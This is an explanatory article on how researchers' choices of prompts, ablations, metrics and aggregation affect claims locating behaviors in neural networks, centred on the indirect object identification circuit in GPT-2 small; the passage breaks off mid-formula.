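# Researcher degrees of freedom in locating model behaviors with interpretability methods

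## What a localization claim is and where choices enter it

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Many of their results are localization claims, meaning claims that some behavior of the network depends on a named part, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron, a feature or a set of connections. A well-known example is the claim that 26 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small are mostly responsible for picking the right name to finish a certain kind of sentence.

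To make such a claim, a researcher has to choose prompts, a way to intervene on the network, a way to score the result, and a cutoff, among other things. Often a choice has several reasonable options, and different options can lead the researcher to different parts of the network. Such a choice is called a researcher degree of freedom.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Each layer in turn reads from this list and adds its output to it.

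Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between token positions. For instance, a head can carry a name from the start of a sentence to its end. The MLP block processes each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons. The activations of a head, block or neuron are the numbers it outputs on a given prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

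GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. These are the components researchers usually intervene on. Because they all write to one shared stream, a later component can read from any earlier one, and researchers call each of these possible links an edge. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges when each head has three separate inputs (two determine which positions the head attends to, and the third determines what it copies). If the three inputs are merged into one, the same count gives 11,611. The size of the search space therefore already depends on how finely the researcher divides the model.

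### Indirect object identification

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for this kind of work, calls IOI the most replicated task in the field.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task and tested GPT-2 small on prompts built from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. The probability of the correct name averaged only 49%, however, because the model also assigns probability to many other words. *Reading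 Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's IOI accuracy at roughly 80%, probably because it used a stricter scoring rule or different prompts. How well GPT-2 small appears to perform the task therefore depends on which of these figures is used.

To explain the behavior, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries it out. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, steer attention away from the repeated name. The name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Including helpers, backups and a few heads that make the right answer less likely, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

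### Four ways of locating a behavior

The first is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the normal prompt and on a corrupted version, altered so that the behavior should disappear. For IOI, Wang and colleagues replaced the original names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats. The researcher then reruns the normal prompt but overwrites one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, that component was carrying something necessary for the task.

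Patching also works in the other direction. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, gave a sound-classifying transformer a recording of rain, but replaced the output of its first MLP block with the output that block had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The "vacuum cleaner" logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the model changed its answer. The substitution worked in each of the first three blocks, so the experiment supports locating the behavior early in the network better than it supports locating it in any single block.

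Circuit discovery repeats this test over the whole network. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated it with the ACDC algorithm, which starts at the output and works backward. At each edge, ACDC swaps in the corrupted activation and measures how much further the output moves from the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model has to supply a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. In one experiment, even the order in which the algorithm visited the edges affected the result.

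Probing does not interfere with the model. The researcher records activations, labels each prompt with some property (say, which name occurs twice) and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations. If the probe does well at a layer, that layer contains the information, but the model may not use it there. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) advise treating probe results only as hypotheses to check with interventions.

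Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that takes an activation x and rewrites it as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Cirillo and colleagues describe, training minimizes

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1$$

where x̂ is the reconstruction and h lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term punishes a poor reconstruction, the second punishes heavy use of features, and the researcher sets λ, the exchange rate between the two. A localization claim can then name a feature in place of a neuron.

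In the fourth approach, editing, the researcher decides which layers hold a piece of knowledge, changes the weights in those layers, and checks whether the model gives the new answer while its other answers stay the same.

### The choices in order

The four approaches work very differently, but a patching study of IOI involves most of the decisions that arise in any of them.

1. Behavior and prompts. The researcher decides what counts as the behavior, writes prompts that bring it out, and decides how to corrupt them.
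2. Intervention. Removing a component's contribution (ablation) can mean setting it to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt. Wang and colleagues used averages. Conmy and colleagues preferred values from another prompt, citing the worry that zeros and averages push a network into states it never reaches by itself.
3. Metric. Candidates include the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, and the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.
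4. Per-prompt score. The effect on one prompt can be the raw change in the metric, or that change as a fraction of the gap between the normal and corrupted runs.
5. Combination across prompts. A mean, a median and a ratio of two means can rank the same heads differently.
6. Selection of components. The researcher decides which kinds of component are eligible and how large an effect earns a place. The IOI circuit has no MLP blocks because the study left them out of the search. Removing most MLP blocks one at a time did little damage, but removing every one after the first layer destroyed the behavior.
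7. Evaluation. Faithfulness compares the full model with the circuit running alone, the rest of the network ablated. The 26 heads reached a logit difference 0.46 short of the full 3.56, or 87% of it.
8. Verbal claim. "These heads contribute to IOI" and "these heads perform IOI" can rest on the same numbers.

A specification is one complete set of choices, from prompts to final threshold. If each of the seven steps other than wording had just three options, there would be 3^7 = 2,187 specifications. In practice, there are more options. Mahale counted 18,480 specifications for IOI on GPT-2 small alone, using options that already existed in published work and intending to run all of them (a multiverse analysis).

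Conmy and colleagues found that the best metric and the best ablation vary with the task, so researchers cannot settle these choices one at a time. Their algorithm recovered known circuits very well on a code-completion task when it used that task's own metric, but on IOI the task's own metric, the logit difference, made its performance worse. On two tiny networks built to run known programs, the algorithm did poorly when it patched in corrupted activations but recovered the circuit perfectly when it patched in zeros.

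### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used it for the decisions researchers make when collecting and analyzing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to drop, which conditions to compare, and what to control for. To show that such decisions can produce evidence for an impossible effect, they ran a real experiment on whether a song could make people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the ages of the participants' fathers, the researchers found that the Beatles group was younger, at 20.1 versus 21.5 years (p = 0.040). This result is significant by the usual convention, because data this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if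 the song had no effect.

They also simulated the problem by drawing 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect and counting how often a researcher with some freedom could find at least one significant result. A single fixed test would give a false positive 5% of the time.

| Freedom the simulated researcher had | False positives |
|---|---|
| Two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
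| Ten more observations per condition if the first test failed | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Dropping one of three conditions, or none | 12.6% |
| Outcome measures and extra observations | 14.4% |
| Those two plus gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

These are all ordinary practices, and Simmons and colleagues attributed them to ambiguity about the right decision combined with the wish for a result, not to cheating. In about 30 psychology articles that measured reaction times, they found cutoffs for a "too slow" response ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, each justifiable.

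The same mechanism applies in interpretability. Someone who tries several metrics and ablations and then writes up the one with the cleanest circuit is more likely to report a clean circuit, whatever the network is doing. The percentages don't carry over, because a circuit usually rests on an effect size and a cutoff, so there is no 5% error rate to inflate.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that running only one analysis does not rule out researcher degrees of freedom. A researcher can (1) run the only test there is, (2) choose one of many tests before seeing the data, (3) run one test after seeing the data, when different data would have led to a different test, or (4) run many tests and report the best. Gelman and Loken write that people accused of (4) tend to answer as if they had done (2), when they actually did (3). In symbols, (3) is T(y; φ(y)), where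 y is the data and φ stands for the analysis choices, which depend on y. An error rate describes how a procedure behaves over all the datasets it could be applied to, so choosing the analysis to suit each dataset raises the error rate, even if the researcher only ever runs one test.

Their example is a theory that Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. A researcher could claim support for the theory if the pattern appeared only among men, by saying that men are more ideological, or only among women, by saying that women are more sensitive to context. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, gives a more mundane case in which a researcher transforms a variable because it is skewed in this sample, but would have left it alone in a sample where it was not.

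Circuit work involves choices like these. Wang and colleagues preferred to replace a component's output with its average rather than with zero. They argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may rely on the average output, and they also found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. The decision was probably right and hardly counts as fishing, but it depended in part on how the results looked, and it could have gone the other way with a different network.

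Conmy and colleagues describe the normal workflow as a loop in which researchers slightly change the dataset or the level of detail and repeat the analysis "until they are satisfied with the explanation". Sharkey and colleagues add that papers usually present only the final description. Readers therefore cannot tell how many choices the researchers made along the way.

How much this matters depends on the size of the effects. Gelman and Loken grant that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, big samples and little measurement error. Interpretability researchers can get big samples, since a template can produce as many prompts as they want, but not all the effects they study are large. The weakest heads in the IOI circuit account for only about 1% of the logit difference, and heads with such small effects are the most likely to enter or leave the circuit when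 the cutoff or the set of prompts changes.

### Seventy teams and one brain-imaging dataset

Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave the same data to 70 research teams to see what flexibility does among working scientists rather than in simulations. Their study, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, is the closest thing other sciences have to a test of localization claims.

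The data were functional MRI (fMRI) scans of 108 people who accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. This kind of scan divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, and researchers test which of them respond to some aspect of the task. The organizers fixed nine hypotheses in advance, each tying activity in a named brain region to a feature of the gambles. All but one of the teams had published fMRI work. They had up to 100 days to analyze the data as they normally would and answer yes or no to each hypothesis.

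No two teams used the same pipeline. On one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result, and on three others only 5.7% did. On the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% for an even split. The teams diverged even though they had less reason than usual to seek a positive result, since they had been promised authorship for taking part.

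Not all of this variation came from defensible choices. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps showing the opposite pattern to most others, and four of those teams had used statistical models that failed to separate the effect of a possible gain from general activity during the task. The organizers also applied one threshold rule and one anatomical definition to every team's maps, and about as much disagreement remained.

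The results were more encouraging when the organizers combined the maps statistically. They found support for four of the nine hypotheses, including three on which most teams had answered no.

How closely the maps agree also depends on the measure used. Across all voxels, the teams' final maps agreed 93% to 99% of the time, mostly because nearly every voxel was inactive in nearly every map. When the organizers counted only voxels active in at least one of the two maps being compared, the typical overlap was between 0.00 and 0.06.

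That second measure is in effect the Jaccard index, which circuit researchers use as well. It divides the number of members two sets share by the number of members in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two circuits of 20 edges share 10, they contain 30 different edges between them, so their Jaccard index is 10/30, or 0.33. The same circuits agree on 99.9% of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, but that figure is not very informative because almost all of those edges are in neither circuit.

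In that example, half of each circuit is shared, but the index is only a third. The index also depends on circuit size. A 20-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 200-edge circuit scores 0.10, though the two do not contradict each other. A low score can still be far above chance. By Mahale's formula, two random 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would score about 0.003.

### Three sources of disagreement

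Two studies can attribute the same behavior to different parts of a network for at least three reasons, which require different remedies.

Sampling noise is the simplest source of disagreement. Two researchers follow the same specification but draw different prompts, so an attention head near the cutoff ends up in only one of their circuits. Using more prompts will reduce this kind of disagreement.

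Using more prompts does not reduce the variation caused by analysts' choices. If one researcher sets an attention head's output to zero and another sets it to its average, they are measuring two different quantities, and unlimited data would only let them measure the difference more precisely. Researchers can detect this variation by holding the prompts fixed and changing the specification.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. In a toy example from Wang and colleagues, a model contains two identical but separate circuits that run in parallel, and it produces the right answer if either one does. Two researchers who each find a different circuit will both correctly measure perfect faithfulness, even though each has found only half of the mechanism.

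*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish, classifies these problems a little differently. It groups variation across datasets, random seeds and analysis settings as estimation error, and treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem. It also lists two failures that can occur even when everyone agrees. No explanation of the permitted kind may fit the network well, or a researcher may measure one thing and claim another, for example by reporting a successful probe as proof that the model computes what the probe can read.

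The paper also argues that non-identifiability and analyst choice reinforce each other. When many explanations fit, small differences in procedure determine which one a study reaches. If so, a disagreement that seems to be about methods may stem from the network itself, and requiring everyone to use the same method would produce agreement without making the answer more correct.

Something like the toy example happened in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backups and the heads that push against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of their 26-head circuit was off by 0.46, so faithfulness alone would have favored the simpler one. They then removed the same heads from each circuit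 and from the full model, and checked whether the circuit still behaved like the model. The 26-head circuit did better than the simpler one when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when an algorithm searched for the most damaging sets, the gap between the 26-head circuit and the full model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the simpler circuit did about as badly.

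## Prompts, interventions and metrics

Most localization claims start with a score for each component, which expresses how much the behavior depends on it. To score one attention head in GPT-2 small by activation patching, a researcher would

1. run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and record Mary's logit minus John's,
2. run it on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the head's output,
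3. run the clean prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and record the logit difference again, and
4. subtract the first logit difference from the second.

For one pair of prompts, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score as the patched run minus the clean run:

$$S(e,x,x_{\text{corr}})=Y\big(x,M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big)-Y\big(x,M_e(x)\big)$$

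Here e is the component, x is the clean prompt, x_corr is the corrupted prompt, M_e is the component's activation on a given prompt, and Y is the metric. Statisticians call this quantity the natural indirect effect because it is the part of the effect of changing the prompt that passes through e. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 2.5 in the patched run, the score is −1.0, which means that the head was increasing the logit difference.

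A head has no score of its own. It has one only relative to a corrupted prompt, a replacement value and a metric, and changing any of them gives a different number for the same head. (The number also varies from prompt to prompt, which is the subject of the next section.)

### What the replacement value removes

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling (using a value from another prompt) remove different information. A head's output on an IOI prompt may carry information shared by all such prompts (a name should come next) and information that varies between them (which name). Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation and resampling mostly remove what varies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) therefore recommends zero ablation to researchers who want their circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation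 to those who want only the choice between names.

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm recovered the circuits of two tiny networks with known programs when it replaced activations with zeros, but not when it replaced them with activations from corrupted prompts (resampling). The results differed because the answer key listed the edges needed under zero ablation. For example, one network outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x", and one of its edges carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves the edge's useful content and makes the edge appear unnecessary, while zeroing it breaks the program. When Miller and colleagues rewrote the key for resampling, and adapted two other discovery algorithms to work on edges, all three algorithms scored perfectly.

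Resampling also inserts information from the corrupted prompt. Miller and colleagues tested a model that names which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling the whole model reduced accuracy to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model answered for that athlete.

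Replacing connections with their averages can leave information about the input in the model. *FlyHack* (2026) reports a search through ten models of a fly's visual system, each with 604 connections, for small sets of connections that reproduce the model's response to moving patterns on at least six of eight video clips. With the other connections set to zero, a step-by-step search found no such set of up to 60 connections in any model, and taking the connections with the largest individual effects required a median of 320. With the other connections set to their average over the same clip, the step-by-step search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. Most of these small sets were artifacts, because the averages still carried information about the clip.

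### Corrupting and restoring

The four steps above corrupt one component in a clean run. Researchers also do the reverse, running the corrupted prompt and restoring one component's clean activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a component C that depends on two others, A and B, to show that the two procedures can find different components.

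| How C depends on A and B | Corrupt A in a clean run | Restore A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both (AND) | C fails, so the test finds A | B is still corrupted and C still fails, so the test misses A |
| C needs either (OR) | B still works and so does C, so the test misses A | C recovers, so the test finds A |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. Corrupting recovers complete AND gates and complete "ADDER" gates, in which contributions sum, but can't recover complete OR gates. A researcher who doesn't know which gates the model contains needs to run both tests.

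### Gaussian noise and swapped tokens

Meng and colleagues (2022) argued that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. They corrupted prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" by adding Gaussian noise to the subject's token embeddings. Other researchers replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) systematically compares the two methods, restoring clean activations one component or group of layers at a time after each type of corruption.

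Noise produced a clear peak in the restoring effect around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, two to five times higher than the barely visible peak from swapping subjects. But on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave a concentration up to four times stronger than noise did.

The two methods also selected different attention heads. On the task of completing a date range with a later year, swapping found three helpful heads in GPT-2 small and noise found seven when probability was the metric. Two heads were in both sets, a Jaccard index of 2/8, or 0.25.

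Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise pushes the model outside its normal range of activations, and they found some evidence for this on IOI. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the names kept this pattern but reversed the roles, whereas adding noise split the attention 26% to 21% between the two names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers, recovered all of the logit difference after a swap but only 49% after noise. Noise also made one early head that detects repeated names look harmful, although it helps with the task. It is hard to defend this last result by saying that noise and swapping answer different questions.

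Real activations do not guarantee a normal state either. Suppose a pair of neurons always stays within a distance of 1 from the origin, and a researcher patches only the first neuron. Taking 0.9 from the point (0.9, 0.1) and inserting it into (0.1, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the origin. Grant and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such patching must eventually leave the natural range if a researcher tries enough pairs. They also analyze when these departures are harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses how to detect the harmful ones in practice, using test cases where the right answer is known.

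Even among swaps, the choice of token affects which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in the IOI prompt, they missed at least two of the three name mover heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three name mover heads with nearly every combination of method and metric, but did not find the S-inhibition heads with any of them. Their explanation is that the second choice changes the names but not their positions, so patching highlights the heads that process the names, which here are the ones that copy them to the output.

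### How the metric changes the ranking

The three common metrics can rank components differently even with the same prompts and intervention. For example, a toy model might have two attention heads and a vocabulary of three tokens, two of which are names. Head A raises the logits of both names by 2, regardless of which is correct, and head B raises only Mary's logit, by 1.

| Head removed | Logits for Mary, John, "the" | Logit difference | Probability of Mary | KL divergence from the intact model |
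|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 0, 2 | 3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| A | 1, −2, 2 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| B | 2, 0, 2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

A matters more than B when measured by probability or KL divergence, but doesn't matter at all when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for IOI because a head like A, which promotes names in general, does not help the model choose between them. Someone studying why the model outputs a name at all would have to include A, and would miss it if they used logit difference.

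Heads that work against the right answer can also be missed when the metric is probability, because probability can't fall below zero. After the second "John" was swapped for "Mary", GPT-2 small gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so such a head could lower it by at most 0.03. The cutoff for detection was a drop of 0.027. One of the two known heads of this kind lowered the probability by 0.022 and was missed, but it was detected when the metric was logit difference.

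The metric also affected Meng and colleagues' claim that the model recalls facts at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at that token and divided them by the effects at the subject's middle tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 by probability but 0.77 by logit difference, meaning the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

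They also compared restoring adjacent MLP layers together with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Restoring 3, 5 and 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively, as adding up the separate effects. A peak from joint restoration therefore reflects the effect of the whole group of layers, not necessarily that of the layer at its center.

### Testing a whole circuit

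Researchers face the same choices when they check a finished circuit by ablating everything outside it. Miller and colleagues identified six: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths, what replacement value to use, at which token positions to intervene, whether to corrupt or restore activations, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

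They then retested the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position, rather than only where the circuit allowed it, also lowered the scores. Some combinations gave results above 100%, where the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Others fell below 0%, where the circuit scored the wrong name higher. Computing the average from more prompts gave higher faithfulness.

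Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its edges and token positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the closest test of their hypothesis. That test's median result was well over 100%, so even it did not show the circuit behaving like the full model.

The strength of the noise used to corrupt prompts has no natural value. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small at nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 and ran circuit discovery repeatedly at each. The circuits changed as the noise grew, and their overlap varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. Small and large disturbances may well travel through different components, but few researchers have a theory for choosing between them. Méloux and colleagues recommend trying a range of amplitudes and reporting how the circuit changes.

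Some choices of intervention change the result less. In their tests on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, switching from averages to resampling, with the other settings fixed, shrank the circuit for completing date ranges from 28 edges to 16. The Jaccard index between the two circuits was 0.571, or 16/28, so the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. For matching verbs to singular and plural nouns, the two circuits had 24 and 25 edges and shared 24.

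### Self-repair

An intervention can also change how the rest of the model behaves. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might have explained the redundancy. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on general text and found self-repair in many later layers of several models, to varying degrees.

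In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found two mechanisms that compensated for removing the name movers on IOI. Backup heads paid more attention to the correct name and copied it, while heads that normally suppress the name paid it less attention and suppressed it less.

Self-repair makes both the name movers and their backups look unimportant in single-component tests, because the backups compensate when the name movers are removed and do little otherwise. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the indirect effect also contains interaction effects, which depend on the state of the other components. In the IOI circuit, these interactions make some heads invisible and inflate the measured effects of others. Changing the estimator or the unit of analysis introduces other failures.

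Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated heads jointly in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they removed the three main name movers, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. Their method ranks the remaining heads by how much each head's effect grows when the name movers are removed.

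This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers. A causal test also supported the result. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.90.

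The method requires the researcher to already know the main components. On other mechanisms, its rank correlation with a direct measure of repair was positive in 11 of 12 cases but weak, averaging 0.12.

Some circuits may not have a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit for telling living things from non-living ones in four models, then searched the rest of each model for a replacement and found almost nothing. The search could have missed a more diffuse backup, but the result suggests that the redundancy in the IOI circuit isn't universal.

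### Patching one direction inside a component

A component's activation is a long list of numbers, and many researchers think a model represents a single feature, such as which name came first, along one direction in the space of possible activations. They therefore patch only along that direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by optimizing it until the patch changes the model's answer in the intended way.

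Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can succeed even where the model doesn't use the feature. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. An input of 1 produces the hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the output is zero times the first value, plus twice the second, plus the third, which is 1. Only the third unit passes the input to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which could affect it, is always zero.

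Now suppose a researcher patches in the value from an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit. This happens because the patch activates the second unit, which is normally dormant, based on variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output.

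Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In an MLP block that contributes almost nothing to IOI, DAS found a direction that reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole block strengthened that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights cancel, the effect fell to 13.5%. The equivalent test on a direction in the residual stream reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They also found an effective direction in the MLP block after replacing its weights with random ones. This is strong evidence that a successful patch alone does not show that the model stores the feature at the patched location.

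Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these cases illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later parts of the network ignore, so a genuine representation may also have a disconnected part. To show this, they apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they remove its disconnected part, the patch produces 1.8 instead of 5.

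That calculation depends on scaling. The patching formula is for unit vectors, but the remaining direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter than that. When it is rescaled to unit length, the patch again produces 5. The corresponding patch for the supposedly illusory direction also produces 5, because only one direction in this network affects its output. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test works.

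Wu and colleagues' objection to the metric is stronger. The 46.7% effect in the MLP block changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. If an intervention moves the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so one that accounts for half of the logit difference would matter. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction could have memorized the answer.

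On IOI, the two groups agree about where the information is. In the residual stream after the same layer, both found a direction that changed at least 70% of answers, and neither thinks the MLP block holds the information. Much of their dispute is about whether the same patch should be described by its result of 46.7% on one metric or 4.2% on another.

### When different interventions answer different questions

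If zero ablation and mean ablation test different things, two researchers who get different circuits from them may both be right, which would be an objection to much of the evidence above. Miller and colleagues take this view, writing that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". The position-carrying edge in the toy network belongs to the circuit under only one of the two definitions of the task, and no further experiment would show that either definition is wrong.

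The objection is sound for such cases, but it doesn't apply to circuits with no path from input to output, which are not correct answers to some other question. Even where the choices do correspond to different questions, a researcher who calls one result *the* circuit for IOI is claiming more than the experiment supports.

A paper can avoid this by making the comparison part of the claim. For example, it might state how much the correct name's lead falls when a head's output at the last token is replaced with its value from a prompt with three unrelated names, while the rest of the model runs normally on a two-name prompt. It should also specify what the corrupted prompt keeps constant, since the experiment can't locate anything responsible for the parts of the behavior that depend on what both prompts share. If the researchers want to claim more, for instance that the model *needs* this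 head to choose the right name, they have to show that the effect survives other reasonable replacement values and look for backup components that take over when the head is removed. By that standard, the three main name movers in GPT-2 small contribute to the choice but are not necessary for it, since the model keeps 89% of its logit difference without them.

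## Combining effects across prompts

An attention head might lower the logit difference by 1.0 on one pair of prompts and by 0.2 on another. To claim that the head matters for IOI in general, a researcher has to combine the scores from many prompts into one number, and how they combine them can change which components are included in the circuit.

### Means, medians and votes

Suppose two edges have the following effects on five prompts.

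| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the circuit can include only one edge, ranking by mean effect selects A, and ranking by median effect selects B. Both choices are defensible, because A has the larger total effect over the dataset (2.5 against 1.5), but B has three times A's effect on four out of five prompts.

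The mean's choice also depends more on the sample of prompts than the median's does. A random draw of five prompts from these five, with replacement, misses prompt 5 about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the mean then selects B. The median switches to A only if prompt 5 comes up at least three times, which happens in 6% of draws.

Researchers can also combine prompts by vote, keeping the components that appear in at least a given share of the circuits found for individual prompts. In the example, B would be selected on four prompts and A on one, so a 50% vote selects B and a unanimous vote selects nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied this method to 1,000 prompts per task, across six tasks and five models. The heads and MLP blocks that passed a 50% vote made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own circuit, while those that passed a unanimous vote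 made up an average of 38.5%. For individual neurons, even a 50% vote covered only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit.

Researchers who report effects as percentages must also choose how to combine them. Suppose an edge accounts for 1.0 of a logit difference of 4.0 on one prompt and for all of a logit difference of 0.5 on another. Averaging the two percentages gives 62.5%, while dividing the total effect by the total logit difference gives 33%. The first method gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers the right answer.

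### Exact scores, EAP and EAP-IG

When researchers use the mean, they are estimating the average effect of an edge e over all the prompts they could have written:

$$\hat\mu_e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(e,x_i,x_{\text{corr},i})$$

Here S is the patching score defined earlier and n is the number of prompt pairs. Computing S exactly takes about two runs of the model for each edge on each prompt. For the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and 100 prompts, that is about 6.5 million runs, so most researchers approximate S.

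Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the slope of the metric. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

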